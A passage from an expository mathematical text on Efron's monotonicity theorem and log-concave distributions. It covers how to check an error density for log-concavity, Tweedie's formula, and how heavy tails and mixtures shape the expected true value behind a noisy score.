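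Oudghiri assumes the order-k condition for both densities, but the proof uses it only for the density of X. The density of V is only a non-negative weight, as it was in the one-variable proof. A corollary is that sums of independent terms with Pólya frequency densities of order k have densities of the same order, which Schoenberg, and Karlin and Proschan, had already established.

The paper also extends Efron's theorem for functions of both terms. If, for some a ≥ 0, e^(−av)Ψ(v, x) never decreases in v and e^(−ax)Ψ(v, x) never decreases in x, then e^(−as)E[Ψ(V, X) | S = s] never decreases in s. This follows from applying Efron's theorem to e^(−a(v + x))Ψ(v, x) and taking the exponential factor outside the expectation, since V + X = s once the score is fixed. For a positive Ψ, this means that if each extra unit of either term multiplies Ψ by at least e^a, each extra unit of score multiplies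 the expectation of Ψ given the score by at least e^a. The same result holds for whole-number terms.

Other factors that depend only on the sum work equally well. If V and X are positive, vx/(v + x) increases in each argument, so E[VX | S = s]/s never decreases. This means the expected product grows at least in proportion to the score. Applying Efron's theorem directly to vx would show only that the expected product never decreases. For two exponential terms with the same mean, V is uniform between 0 and s given the score, and the expected product is s²/6.

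### Terms that compete for a fixed sum

With two terms and a fixed score, a higher true value always means a lower error, but with three terms a higher true value can come with a higher value of one of the errors. Let the true value V and the error X₁ each be a whole number from 0 to 5, all equally likely, and let the error X₂ be 0 or 10 with equal probability. The score V + X₁ + X₂ is 10 only if V and X₁ are both 5 and X₂ is 0, or V and X₁ are both 0 and X₂ is 10. V and X₁ are therefore equal for every item with this score, so learning that X₁ is 5, its maximum, raises the expected true value from 2.5 to 5.

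*Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* (Joag-Dev and Proschan, 1983) defines random variables as negatively associated if any non-decreasing function of one group of them and any non-decreasing function of a separate group have a covariance of zero or less. It follows from Efron's theorem that independent log-concave terms have this property once their sum is fixed.

Divide the terms into two groups, and let F and G be non-decreasing functions of the first and second group. Fix the total at s, and let t be the sum of the first group, so that the second group sums to s − t. By Efron's theorem, the expectation of F given t never falls as t rises. The expectation of G never rises, because the sum available to the second group shrinks. These two expectations therefore have a covariance of zero or less as t varies. For a given t the two groups are independent, so no other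 covariance contributes, and the covariance of F and G is zero or less. (If some terms appear in neither function, add them to the second group.)

One example in Joag-Dev and Proschan's paper is the multinomial distribution, which describes how many times each face appears in a fixed number of die rolls. These counts have the same distribution as independent Poisson counts with a fixed sum, so the argument above applies to them.

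### Outcomes measured against a noisy score

Hwang and Stefanski's result on measurement error follows from the one-variable case. Let Y be the outcome, such as a worker's output, and let ρ(v) = E[Y | V = v] be its average given the true value, which never decreases in v. If the error affects neither the outcome nor what one would predict about it once V is known, then

E[Y | S = s] = E[ρ(V) | S = s]

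and the right side never falls when the error is independent of V and log-concave. Hwang and Stefanski assumed that V was log-concave too, but here that assumption is unnecessary.

The full theorem matters when the outcome depends on the error as well as the true value. For example, a worker's salary may rise with both ability and luck on an entrance test, because the employer saw the test result. The average salary for workers with ability v and luck x is then a function Ψ(v, x). If Ψ never decreases in either term, the theorem implies that average salary never falls as the test score rises. The proof uses the log-concavity of both V and X.

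### A recent use: random interfaces

Mathematicians still use the theorem outside scoring. In *Hydrodynamic limit for a class of degenerate convex ∇φ-interface models*, Dario (2024) studies random surfaces made of heights at the points of a grid. A convex energy makes steep surfaces unlikely, and for steep slopes it grows like the slope to a power r greater than 2. One step requires a bound on the difference D between two neighbouring heights. D has a log-concave distribution, so its tail falls at least exponentially fast, but Dario needs it to fall much faster.

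The proof removes part of the energy at one grid point, leaving an energy that is still convex. Let B be the height difference on this modified surface. Let A be an independent variable whose density is proportional to the exponential of minus the removed energy, so its tail falls like exp(−cK^r) at distance K. The density of D is proportional to the product of the densities of A and B, so D has the same distribution as A given that A − B = 0. Both A and −B are log-concave.

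Now take a non-negative, non-decreasing function F that grows rapidly but still has a finite expectation under A. By Efron's theorem, E[F(A) | A − B = s] is at least as large for every positive s as it is at s = 0. Its value at zero is therefore no larger than its average over all positive s, which gives

E[F(D)] ≤ E[F(A)] ÷ P(A > B)

Dario shows that the probability on the right stays above a positive constant. With F(y) = exp(cy^r/2) for positive y and 0 otherwise, the inequality implies that the probability of a height difference above K is at most a constant times exp(−cK^r/2). The same argument with the signs reversed covers large negative differences.

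## Checking whether a distribution is log-concave

Someone choosing by score should check the error's density first, since an independent, log-concave error is enough to keep the expected true value from falling as the score rises. The same check works for the density of V, which matters for the upper bound on the slope of m and for functions of both terms. The check needs a formula for the density. If there is only a sample of observed errors, a statistical test is needed instead.

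### The test

Write g for the density. The check has three steps.

1. Make sure that the support is an interval. If errors near −1 and near 1 both occur but errors near 0 never do, g is not log-concave.
2. Take the logarithm of g. A constant that multiplies g becomes an added constant, which doesn't affect the shape, so one can drop it.
3. Differentiate twice. If the second derivative of log g is zero or negative throughout the support, g is log-concave. If it is positive anywhere, g is not.

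If a density g has kinks, where the second derivative does not exist, one can instead check that the first derivative of log g, which equals g′/g, never rises as x increases. Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, prove that this condition is equivalent to log-concavity when g has a continuous derivative. At a kink, the slope of log g must jump down. For example, if g is proportional to e^|x| between −1 and 1, the second derivative of log g is zero everywhere except at 0, where the slope jumps up from −1 to 1, so g is not log-concave. A density that jumps inside its support is not log-concave either, because a log-concave density is continuous there, as An (1995) notes in *Log-concave Probability Distributions*. Jumps at the ends of the support are allowed.

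Three equally spaced points are enough to show that a density is not log-concave. A log-concave density g satisfies g(c)² ≥ g(a)g(b) whenever c is the midpoint of a and b. The standard Cauchy density at 1, 2 and 3 is proportional to 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10. The square of the middle value, 1/25, is less than the product of the outer two, 1/20, so the Cauchy density is not log-concave.

### Four densities worked through

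Every normal density passes, because the second derivative of its logarithm is −1/σ² everywhere, as noted at the start.

For a Laplace density g with scale b, log g is −|x|/b plus a constant. Its slope is 1/b to the left of zero and −1/b to the right. The second derivative is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it doesn't exist, but the slope falls there, so the Laplace density is also log-concave. It is not strictly log-concave, because log g is linear on each side of zero.

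A gamma density with shape k and scale θ is proportional to x^(k−1)e^(−x/θ) for positive x. Here

log g = (k − 1) log x − x/θ + constant

(log g)′ = (k − 1)/x − 1/θ

(log g)″ = (1 − k)/x²

A gamma density is log-concave exactly when its shape k is at least 1, because the second derivative of its logarithm is then zero or negative. At k = 1 the density is exponential and its logarithm is a straight line. When k is below 1, the second derivative is positive at every x, so the density is log-convex, meaning its logarithm bends upward. The square of a standard normal variable has a gamma density with shape 1/2, so an error with this distribution is not log-concave.

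Student's t distribution is a common model for errors that are occasionally very large. Its parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls the tails, which are heavier when ν is smaller, and ν = 1 gives the Cauchy distribution. The density is proportional to (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), so

(log g)′ = −(ν + 1)x/(ν + x²)

(log g)″ = −(ν + 1)(ν − x²)/(ν + x²)²

For Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the second derivative of the log density is negative in the middle and turns positive once |x| exceeds √ν, so the density is not log-concave for any ν. This is harder to notice as ν grows, because fewer errors are larger than √ν in absolute value. The share is half when ν is 1, about 12% when ν is 4, about 1.5% when ν is 9, and fewer than one in 100,000 when ν is 30. With ν = 30, a sample of ten thousand errors would usually contain none that large.

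### Common distributions

The next table gives the result for common continuous distributions in their standard forms. Bagnoli and Bergstrom reach the same verdict on every row.

| Distribution | Density, up to a constant | Second derivative of log density | Log-concave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | e^(−x²/2) | −1 | Yes |
| Logistic | e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))² | −2g(x) | Yes |
| Laplace | e^(−x) for x ≥ 0, e^x for x < 0 | 0, with a downward jump in slope at 0 | Yes |
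| Gumbel | exp(−x − e^(−x)) | −e^(−x) | Yes |
| Exponential | e^(−x), x ≥ 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Uniform | 1, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Gamma, shape k | x^(k−1)e^(−x), x > 0 | (1 − k)/x² | Only if k ≥ 1 |
| Weibull, shape k | x^(k−1)exp(−x^k), x > 0 | (1 − k)(1 + kx^k)/x² | Only if k ≥ 1 |
| Beta, parameters a and b | x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1), 0 < x < 1 | (1 − a)/x² + (1 − b)/(1 − x)² | Only if a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 |
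| Student's t | (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2) | −(ν + 1)(ν − x²)/(ν + x²)² | No |
| Cauchy | 1/(1 + x²) | 2(x² − 1)/(1 + x²)² | No |
| Pareto, index β | x^(−β−1), x ≥ 1 | (β + 1)/x² | No |
| Log-normal | (1/x)exp(−(log x)²/2), x > 0 | (log x)/x² | No |

Bagnoli and Bergstrom's table of distributions that aren't log-concave has two misprints. The beta entry gives the condition as a parameter above 1 instead of below 1, and the second derivative for Student's t has the wrong leading factor. Their discussion of the individual distributions has the correct versions.

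The log-normal density in the table is not log-concave for any value of σ, the standard deviation of log X, but σ affects the density's shape as well as its scale, so it changes where log-concavity fails. If log X has mean μ, the second derivative of the log density is (log x − μ + σ² − 1)/(σ²x²), which is positive when x > e^(μ + 1 − σ²). With σ = 1, the failure begins at the median. With σ = 0.1, it begins at about 2.7 times the median, almost ten standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale, where observations practically never occur.

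Saumard and Wellner add the family of densities proportional to exp(−|x|^r/r), whose tails get lighter as r increases. The family includes the Laplace density (r = 1) and the normal density (r = 2). Its members are log-concave exactly when r is at least 1, which is also when they are light-tailed.

For counts, the easiest check is the ratio p_(x+1)/p_x, which must never rise as x increases.

| Distribution of counts | Ratio p_(x+1)/p_x | Log-concave? |
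|---|---|---|
| Binomial, n trials with success probability θ | (n − x)θ/((x + 1)(1 − θ)) | Yes |
| Poisson, mean λ | λ/(x + 1) | Yes |
| Geometric, p_x proportional to θ^x | θ | Yes |
| Negative binomial, with parameters r and θ | θ(x + r)/(x + 1) | Only if r ≥ 1 |

An lists all four as log-concave without giving a condition for the negative binomial, which is not log-concave when r is below 1 because the ratio then rises with x. An's definition also compares successive possible values however far apart they are, so the earlier error of 0 or 3 counts as log-concave under it, even though that error made the value curve fall.

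### Operations that preserve log-concavity

Few real errors come straight from a table, but several operations turn log-concave densities into new ones.

Shifting an error, rescaling it or reversing its sign preserves log-concavity, because it only moves, stretches or reflects the graph of log g. A constant bias in a rater's scores therefore makes no difference, nor does the choice of units. Nonlinear transformations can destroy log-concavity. The exponential of a normal variable is log-normal and the exponential of an exponential variable is Pareto, and neither distribution is log-concave. Taking the kth root of an exponential variable gives a Weibull density with shape k, which is log-concave for every k of 1 or more.

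Sums of independent log-concave terms are log-concave, as the proof of the full theorem showed, but a sum can also be log-concave when its terms are not. For example, the squares of two independent standard normal variables each have a gamma density with shape 1/2, which is not log-concave, but their sum has an exponential density, which is. A log-concave density for the score therefore does not establish that the error's density is log-concave.

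The product of two log-concave densities is log-concave, because their logarithms add and the sum of two concave functions is concave. Rescaling the product to have area one keeps it log-concave. The true values of items with score s have a density proportional to f(v)g(s − v), which is log-concave if V and X both are, so the true values behind any given score form a single hump. Using the same rule, An shows that when independent errors share a log-concave density, their median, their maximum and every other ranked value also have log-concave densities. With five raters and G(x) for the probability of an error below x, the median error has density proportional to G(x)²(1 − G(x))²g(x), and each factor is log-concave. A panel can therefore report its median rating instead of its average without losing log-concavity.

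Truncation, which means discarding all errors outside an interval, changes log g inside the interval only by a constant, so it preserves log-concavity. It can also create it. Bagnoli and Bergstrom point out that Student's t becomes log-concave when truncated to the interval from −√ν to √ν. Clipping can make the expected true value fall as the score rises, because it moves each outlying error to the nearest end of the interval and so puts positive probability on the endpoints. For example, let the true value V be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the error be standard normal, clipped to between −1 and 1. As the score passes 1, the expected true value drops from about 0.54 to about 0.37, because items with true values near zero can then reach that score with an error of exactly 1.

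The last rule concerns marginals. If several quantities have a joint density that is log-concave as a function of all of them together, then each quantity has a log-concave density on its own. This is Prékopa's theorem, and one of the proofs in Saumard and Wellner's review lines up two distributions by quantile, much as the proof of Efron's theorem for two terms did. Let p(x, y) be the joint density and let q(y) = ∫ p(x, y) dx be the marginal density of y. Take two values y₁ and y₂ with midpoint ȳ. For each fraction u, let x₁(u) be the point with a fraction u of the area under p(·, y₁) to its left, so that x₁′(u) = q(y₁)/p(x₁, y₁). Define x₂(u) in the same way from y₂, and let x̄(u) be the midpoint of x₁(u) and x₂(u). Then

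q(ȳ) ≥ ∫₀¹ p(x̄, ȳ) · ½(x₁′ + x₂′) du ≥ ∫₀¹ √(p(x₁, y₁)p(x₂, y₂)) · √(x₁′x₂′) du = √(q(y₁)q(y₂))

The second inequality holds because p is log-concave (first factor) and an arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean (second factor). This gives the midpoint inequality for q, so q is log-concave.

### Mixtures

A mixture of log-concave distributions need not be log-concave. In a mixture, each item receives one of several errors at random, rather than the sum of them all. This happens, for example, when two raters with different habits each mark half the items.

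Suppose a fraction wᵢ of errors comes from a component with density gᵢ, so that g = Σ wᵢgᵢ. At each x, let πᵢ(x) be the share of errors of size x that come from component i. Differentiating log g twice gives

(log g)″ = average of (log gᵢ)″ + variance of (log gᵢ)′

where the average and the variance both use the weights πᵢ(x). If the components are log-concave, the first term is zero or negative, but the second is never negative. The mixture fails wherever the slopes of the components differ by too much.

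Take equal parts of two normal densities with means −a and a and the same variance τ². Their slopes are −(x + a)/τ² and −(x − a)/τ², which differ by 2a/τ² at every x. If π is the share from the first component, the variance of the slopes is π(1 − π)(2a/τ²)², so

(log g)″ = −1/τ² + 4π(1 − π)a²/τ⁴

The right side is largest when π = 1/2, which happens at x = 0, and there it equals (a² − τ²)/τ⁴. The mixture is therefore log-concave exactly when a ≤ τ, that is, when the two means are at most two standard deviations apart.

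The same limit applies to unequal parts, because π equals 1/2 at some x. *Universal inference meets random projections* (Dunn, Gangrade and colleagues, 2021) uses the unit-variance case, where the means may be at most 2 apart, to try out a test for log-concavity. When the parts are equal, a second peak appears as soon as a exceeds τ, so the failure is visible in a graph of the density, but unequal parts can fail without producing a second peak. Suppose a marker's error is standard normal on 99% of papers and normal with mean 3 and variance 1 on the rest. The density has only one peak, but its logarithm bends upward around x = 3, with a second derivative of about 1.25.

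A mixture of components with the same mean but different variances can also fail to be log-concave, because the slopes of the components' log densities move further apart as |x| grows. If 99% of errors are standard normal and the other 1% are normal with a standard deviation of 3, an error of about 3.6 is equally likely to come from either component, and the second derivative of log g there is about 2. The upward bend is sharper when wide errors are rarer. If only one error in a million comes from the wide component, the two components are equally likely at about 5.8, where the second derivative is about 6.

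Mixtures of log-convex densities are always log-convex, as An proves. An exponential density is both log-concave and log-convex because its logarithm is linear, so a mixture of exponentials is log-convex. The mixture is log-concave only if all the means are equal, because otherwise its logarithm is not linear. Pooling raters whose exponential errors have different means therefore always destroys log-concavity. If we know who rated each item, we can avoid the problem by comparing only items with the same rater.

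Some pairs of distributions do have log-concave mixtures. In *Mixture and separation of log-concave measures*, Boedihardjo and Xie (2026) study which pairs of means and covariances allow this in two or more dimensions. If the means and covariances are close enough relative to the spread, some pair of distributions with those means and covariances has a log-concave mixture for all weights. If they are far apart, no pair has a log-concave mixture unless one component has nearly all the weight. Two normal distributions don't always work even when their means and covariances are close enough, so the construction starts by restricting them to a cube, where the slopes of their log densities can differ only by a limited amount.

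### Peaks, hazard rates and tails

Log-concave densities share several properties that are easy to check, and a density that lacks any of them is not log-concave. A log-concave density has a single peak, possibly with a flat top, because a concave function cannot rise again after it has begun to fall. The peak must have finite height, which rules out gamma densities with shape below 1. Saumard and Wellner report that the height of the peak times the standard deviation is at most 1. This product is exactly 1 for the exponential density and about 0.40 for the normal density. Rare but enormous errors raise the product because they increase the standard deviation and hardly lower the peak.

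Another consequence concerns the hazard rate, which is the density divided by the survival function. In reliability theory, it is the rate at which machines of age x break down. For an error, it measures how soon errors that have already reached x run out. To see how it behaves, write its reciprocal as

P(X > x)/g(x) = ∫₀^∞ [g(x + u)/g(x)] du

If g is log-concave, the ratio in the brackets never rises as x increases, for any u. The reciprocal of the hazard rate therefore never rises, so the hazard rate never falls. The exponential density is a borderline case because its hazard rate is constant. A Pareto density with index β has hazard rate β/x, which falls towards zero as x increases.

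If an error's hazard rate never falls, its average excess over a level never grows as the level rises. Standard normal errors above 0 exceed 0 by 0.80 on average, and those above 2 exceed 2 by 0.37. For a Pareto error with index 2, the average excess grows from 10 over a level of 10 to 100 over a level of 100.

The hazard rate also limits the frequency of large errors. Among positive errors with a log-concave density,

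P(X > x + y) ≤ P(X > x) · P(X > y)

If the error distribution is log-concave and 1% of the positive errors exceed 2, at most 0.01% of them exceed 4 and at most one in a million exceed 6. The standard Cauchy distribution is not log-concave. About 30% of its positive errors exceed 2, so log-concavity would allow at most 9% to exceed 4, but about 16% do.

The tails of a log-concave density fall at least exponentially fast, so its mean, variance and all higher moments are finite. The average of e^(tX) is also finite for t close enough to zero. A distribution with infinite variance is therefore not log-concave. Finite moments are not enough to establish log-concavity, however. All moments of the log-normal are finite, but it is not log-concave because its tail is heavier than exponential.

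### Light tails and a single peak are not enough

A density can have all of these properties without being log-concave. One example is the error density of the marker who occasionally adds three points, which has one peak and tails as light as those of a normal density.

A smooth, symmetric density can also fail to be log-concave. Saumard and Wellner give the family of densities proportional to 1/(cosh(θx) + cos(πθ)), for θ between 0 and 1. Every member has a single peak at zero and tails that fall like e^(−θ|x|), but those with θ above 1/2 are not log-concave. When θ is 2/3, the second derivative of log g turns positive once |x| exceeds about 2. As |x| grows, log g first falls more steeply than its final slope and then flattens towards it, which bends the curve upward.

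A rising hazard rate doesn't prove that a density is log-concave either. Bagnoli and Bergstrom's counterexample is a mirror-image Pareto density, whose hazard rate rises but whose left tail is heavy. Even a hazard rate that rises whether the density is read from left to right or from right to left isn't enough. The density (23 + 12x²)/24 between −1/2 and 1/2 has this property, yet it is lowest in the middle and log-convex throughout. Statistical tests for a rising hazard rate alone, such as those An describes, can therefore give evidence against log-concavity but can't confirm it.

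## Working out the expected true value at each score

Efron's theorem gives the direction of the value curve m(s) but not its height. With standard normal true values, the expected true value at a score of 10 can be about 9.1, 5 or 1, depending on the error, even if the error is log-concave in all three cases. Computing the height from the definition of m requires two integrals at every score, but if either V or X is normal, a single derivative of the score's density is enough.

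### Two shortcuts

Suppose that V is normal with mean 0 and variance σ_V², and that the error has any density g. The density of the score is h(s) = ∫ f(s − x) g(x) dx. A normal density with mean 0 satisfies f′(v) = −(v/σ_V²) f(v), so differentiating under the integral gives

h′(s) = −(1/σ_V²) ∫ (s − x) f(s − x) g(x) dx

An item with score s and error x has true value s − x, so the integral is m(s)h(s). Dividing by h(s) gives

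m(s) = −σ_V² (log h)′(s)

If V has mean μ instead of 0, the right side has an extra term, μ. Datta and Polson (2025), in *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula*, credit this result for a normal V to a 1991 paper by Polson. By the formula, m rises wherever log h bends downward, so if V is normal, m never falls if and only if the density of the score is log-concave. This condition is weaker than requiring the error to have a log-concave density, and one can check it on the scores themselves.

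Now suppose that the error is normal with mean 0 and variance σ_X², and that V has any distribution. The same calculation with V and X exchanged shows that the expected error at score s is −σ_X² (log h)′(s). Subtracting it from the score gives

m(s) = s + σ_X² (log h)′(s)

Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula. In *Tweedie Calculus*, Torres (2026) reports that the astronomer Frank Dyson published it in 1926 and attributed it to Arthur Eddington. The name comes from Herbert Robbins, who credited Maurice Tweedie in 1956. The formula moves each score towards values where scores are more common. High scores usually lie where h is falling, so the formula adjusts them downward.

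Tweedie's formula does not contain the distribution of V, so someone who knows the error variance can estimate m from a large collection of scores without first estimating that distribution. Torres points out that this makes the statistical problem much easier. The accuracy of an estimated derivative of h improves as a power of the number of scores, while the accuracy of a reconstructed distribution of V may improve only logarithmically.

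The estimate is least reliable at the highest scores, where data are scarce. One common method fits a polynomial to log h. Datta and Polson prove that with normal error, no distribution of V produces a log h that is a polynomial of degree three or more. The monotonicity result gives a quick explanation. An odd-degree polynomial goes to +∞ at one end, so h would not be a density. A polynomial of even degree four or more must have a negative leading coefficient, so (log h)″ goes to −∞. The slope of m is 1 + σ_X² (log h)″, so m would eventually fall, which is impossible with normal error. If an estimated value curve turns down at the top scores, the polynomial fit may be the cause. Koenker and Mizera (2014) avoided the problem by requiring s²/(2σ_X²) + log h to be convex, which is equivalent to requiring that m never falls.

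Similar formulas exist for other errors. For a Laplace error of scale b, Torres gives one equivalent to

m(s) = s − (1/h(s)) ∫₀^∞ e^(−t/b) [h(s − t) − h(s + t)] dt

The correction compares how common scores are just below s with how common they are just above it. One use is in differential privacy, where data holders protect individuals by adding random noise, often Laplace noise, to statistics before publishing them. They choose the noise, so they can tell users its exact density.

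### Normal and uniform errors

If V and X are both normal with mean 0, both shortcuts give a straight line with slope σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²). The slope is 0.5 when the variances are equal, but only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 when the error's standard deviation is three times that of the true value. In the second case, if V is standard normal, fewer than one item in a thousand scores above 10, yet an item scoring 10 has an expected true value of only 1, and about one item in six has a true value above 1.

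The slope also matters when some items have noisier scores than others. Suppose V is standard normal, one item scores 4 on a test whose error has standard deviation 3, and another scores 1 on a test whose error has standard deviation 1. Their expected true values are 0.4 and 0.5, so the item with the lower score is the better choice. This is consistent with the theorem even though both errors are normal, because the theorem compares scores only under the same error density. When the precision of each score is known, one should rank items by m(s) instead of s.

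Next, let V be standard normal and let the error be uniform between −1 and 1. An item with score s has a true value between s − 1 and s + 1, and within that range the density of V keeps its normal shape. Averaging V over the range gives

m(s) = [f(s − 1) − f(s + 1)] ÷ [Φ(s + 1) − Φ(s − 1)]

where f and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. At a score of 3, this is 0.0539 ÷ 0.0227, or about 2.37. Since no error exceeds 1, m(s) is always at least s − 1, so a high score overstates the true value by at most one point.

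A normal error with the same variance as this uniform error (1/3) would give a slope of 0.75. At a score of 1, the expected true value is similar under both errors, at 0.72 for the uniform error and 0.75 for the normal one. At a score of 10, it is 9.11 for the uniform error and 7.5 for the normal one. The normal error has no upper limit, so the expected overstatement keeps growing with the score.

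### Exponential tails and the plateau

Now let V be standard normal and let the error have the Laplace density ½e^(−|x|). Multiplying a standard normal density by e^v gives a constant times the normal density with mean 1, and multiplying it by e^(−v) gives the same constant times the normal density with mean −1. The first multiplication applies to true values below the score and the second to true values above it. The density of the score is therefore proportional to A + B, where

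A = e^(−s) Φ(s − 1) and B = e^s Φ(−s − 1)

When we differentiate A + B, the terms that come from Φ cancel, which leaves −A + B. The first shortcut then gives

m(s) = (A − B) ÷ (A + B)

The expected true value m is about 0.50 at a score of 1, 0.84 at 2 and 0.97 at 3. As s increases further, B becomes negligible compared with A, and m levels off at 1.

The plateau has the same cause as the flat stretch in the earlier example of a uniform V with Laplace error. If the error has scale b and the score is far above nearly all the true values, the relative likelihood of a true value v is e^(v/b), whatever the score. An error with an exponential tail therefore favours higher values of V, but raising the score further doesn't strengthen that effect.

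As the score rises, the density of V among items with that score approaches f(v)e^(v/b), rescaled to have area one. If the averages below are finite, the value curve approaches the mean of that density:

m(s) → E[V e^(V/b)] ÷ E[e^(V/b)]

For a normal V with mean 0, the limit is σ_V²/b, so halving the scale of the error doubles the limit. Selecting for a higher score does not lower the expected true value, but beyond a certain point it barely raises it, which also limits how much best-of-n can gain from a larger n.

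Two exponential distributions give a simpler formula. Let V have rate 2, so that its density is 2e^(−2v) for positive v and its mean is 0.5, and let the error have rate 1. The density of V given the score is proportional to e^(−2v) × e^(−(s − v)) for v between 0 and s, which is a constant times e^(−v). Its mean is

m(s) = 1 − s/(e^s − 1)

The values at scores of 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.42, 0.69 and 0.84. The curve levels off at 1, twice the average of unselected items. (The value at a score of 1 is below that average because the average score is 1.5.)

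If V has rate α and the error has rate β, the density of V given the score is proportional to e^(−(α − β)v) between 0 and s. When α is larger than β, m levels off at 1/(α − β). When the rates are equal, m(s) = s/2. When α is smaller than β, the expected error levels off instead, and m eventually rises by one point for each point of score. Exchanging the rates 2 and 1 in the example raises m(3) from 0.84 to 2.16. Small differences between the rates also matter. With α = 2 and β = 1.9 the plateau is at 10, and exchanging them removes the plateau. All these densities are log-concave, so log-concavity alone does not determine whether m will level off as selection gets stricter.

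### Errors with heavy tails

With a heavy-tailed error, the tilt towards higher true values fades as the score rises. For Student's t error with ν degrees of freedom, the likelihood of a true value of 1 relative to a true value of 0 at score s is

[(ν + s²) ÷ (ν + (s − 1)²)]^((ν + 1)/2)

With ν = 3, this ratio is about 1.50 at a score of 10 and 1.04 at a score of 100. With standard normal error it is e^(s − 1/2), which grows without limit as s increases. Under the t error, a score of 100 is almost equally likely for every ordinary true value, so it provides very little information about which item is better.

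For standard normal V and t error with ν = 3, numerical integration gives expected true values of m(1) ≈ 0.46 and m(2) ≈ 0.83. The expected true value peaks at about 1.01 near a score of 3.3, then falls to 0.83 at a score of 5 and 0.41 at a score of 10. An item scoring 5 therefore has almost the same expected true value as an item scoring 2, and an item scoring 3 is a better choice than either.

The first shortcut shows how quickly the curve returns to zero. At very high scores, log h has nearly the same slope as log g, which is −(ν + 1)s/(ν + s²), so for standard normal V

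m(s) ≈ (ν + 1)/s

For ν = 3, the approximation gives 0.40 at a score of 10. For ν = 30, it becomes 31/s, so the expected true value returns to zero much more slowly when the error is closer to normal.

The situation reverses when the heavy tail belongs to V. Vaeth (2026), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, uses the fact that exchanging the densities of V and X changes the value curve from m(s) to s − m(s). If V has the t distribution with ν = 3 and the error is standard normal, the expected true value is therefore about 2.0 at a score of 3 and 9.6 at a score of 10. The expected error is now the quantity that rises and then falls back to zero, so one can take a very high score almost at face value. *Prior Distributions for Ranking Problems* (2016) derives an approximation for any smooth density f of V when the error is normal with a small variance:

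s − m(s) ≈ −σ_X² f′(s)/f(s)

The right side tends to zero if f has a power-law tail, as Student's t does. It is constant if the tail is exponential, and it grows without limit if the tail is normal.

Statisticians often choose heavy-tailed models because of this behaviour. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of work on conflicts between two sources of information about the same quantity. Under normal models, the estimate is a compromise that may be implausible according to both sources. Under heavy-tailed models, the estimate usually stays close to one source, and the other loses some or all of its influence as the conflict grows. This helps someone estimating a single quantity, because one absurd measurement does little harm, but it is a problem for someone selecting the highest scores, because those are the scores the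 model discounts.

### Light tails and a falling curve

The value curve can also fall when every tail is light. Let V be standard normal, and let the error come in equal parts from two normal distributions with means −3 and 3 and variance 0.25. An example would be two examiners, one harsh and one generous, who each mark half the papers without signing them. The density of the score is then an equal mixture of normal densities with means −3 and 3 and variance 1.25. Its logarithm has slope [−s + 3 tanh(2.4s)]/1.25, so the first shortcut gives

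m(s) = [s − 3 tanh(2.4s)] ÷ 1.25

At a score of 1, the expected true value is about −1.56. A poor paper with a true value of about −2 can score 1 from the generous examiner, and an exceptional paper with a true value of about 4 can score 1 from the harsh one. The expected value is negative because true values near −2 are far more common than those near 4. By symmetry, a score of −1 has an expected true value of about 1.56.

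The curve falls from about 1.68 at a score of −0.68 to −1.68 at a score of 0.68. It then rises again, with a slope that approaches 0.8, but reaches 1.56 again only at a score of about 4.95, which about 2% of papers exceed. Fewer than 2% of papers score between −0.68 and 0.68, where the curve is falling, but the fall affects many more comparisons. For example, a paper scoring −1 is a better choice than one scoring 4, whose expected true value is 0.8.

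If the two means are −a and a instead, the error's density is log-concave only if a is at most 0.5, but the score's density is log-concave as long as a² is at most 1.25, or a is at most about 1.12. When a is between these two limits, the error fails Efron's condition, but the value curve still never falls because the spread of V smooths out the dip between the error's two peaks. This result depends on V being normal with variance 1 and might not hold for a different V.

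An error with a single peak can break monotonicity just as badly. Let V be standard normal again, and let 90% of the errors be standard normal and the other 10% normal with standard deviation 5. The slope of m would be 1/2 if all errors were of the first kind and 1/26 if all were of the second. The curve m is an average of these two lines, weighted by how likely each kind of error is at a given score. It reaches 1.24 at a score of 3.2 and then drops to 0.25 at a score of 6.2, because a score of 6 almost certainly comes from an error of the second kind. After that it keeps rising, but so slowly that it does not return to 1.24 until a score of about 32, which practically no item reaches.

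The next table collects the worked curves. V is standard normal except in the row for two exponentials.

| Error | Log-concave? | m(1) | m(2) | m(3) | m(5) | m(10) | As s → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | No limit |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | Yes | 0.72 | 1.51 | 2.37 | 4.23 | 9.11 | No limit |
| Laplace, scale 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
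| Exponential, rate 1 (V exponential, rate 2) | Yes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Student's t, ν = 3 | No | 0.46 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Normal, means −3 and 3 | No | −1.56 | −0.80 | 0.00 | 1.60 | 5.60 | No limit |
| 90% narrow, 10% wide | No | 0.48 | 0.93 | 1.23 | 0.40 | 0.38 | No limit |

The tails of V and X determine where the curve ends up, but it can still fall along the way. Both normal mixtures have light tails and no upper limit on m, yet both curves fall steeply at scores that people would actually see. Log-concavity restricts the error density at every point, so it prevents the curve from falling at any score. The curve can still level off at a low value, as the two plateaus at 1 show.

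### Less precise scores

The curves so far compare different scores under the same error, but one can also fix the score and make the error larger. With standard normal V, increasing the standard deviation of a normal error from 1 to 3 cuts the expected true value at every positive score to a fifth of what it was. Vaeth calls this attenuation and works out when it holds beyond the normal case.

An error density g₁ is more precise than another, g₂, if both are symmetric around zero and the ratio g₁(x)/g₂(x) never rises as x moves away from zero. Vaeth proves that if V has a symmetric, log-concave density and g₁ is more precise than g₂, then at every score the expected true value is at least as close to the score under g₁ as under g₂. The theorem also assumes that the densities are positive everywhere, bounded and smooth, with finite means, although a limiting argument extends it to uniform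 densities.

The proof pairs each error with its mirror image. Take a score s above the mean of V. If the error has size x, the true value is either s − x or s + x, and the two errors are equally common. Averaging over the pair puts the expected true value below the score by

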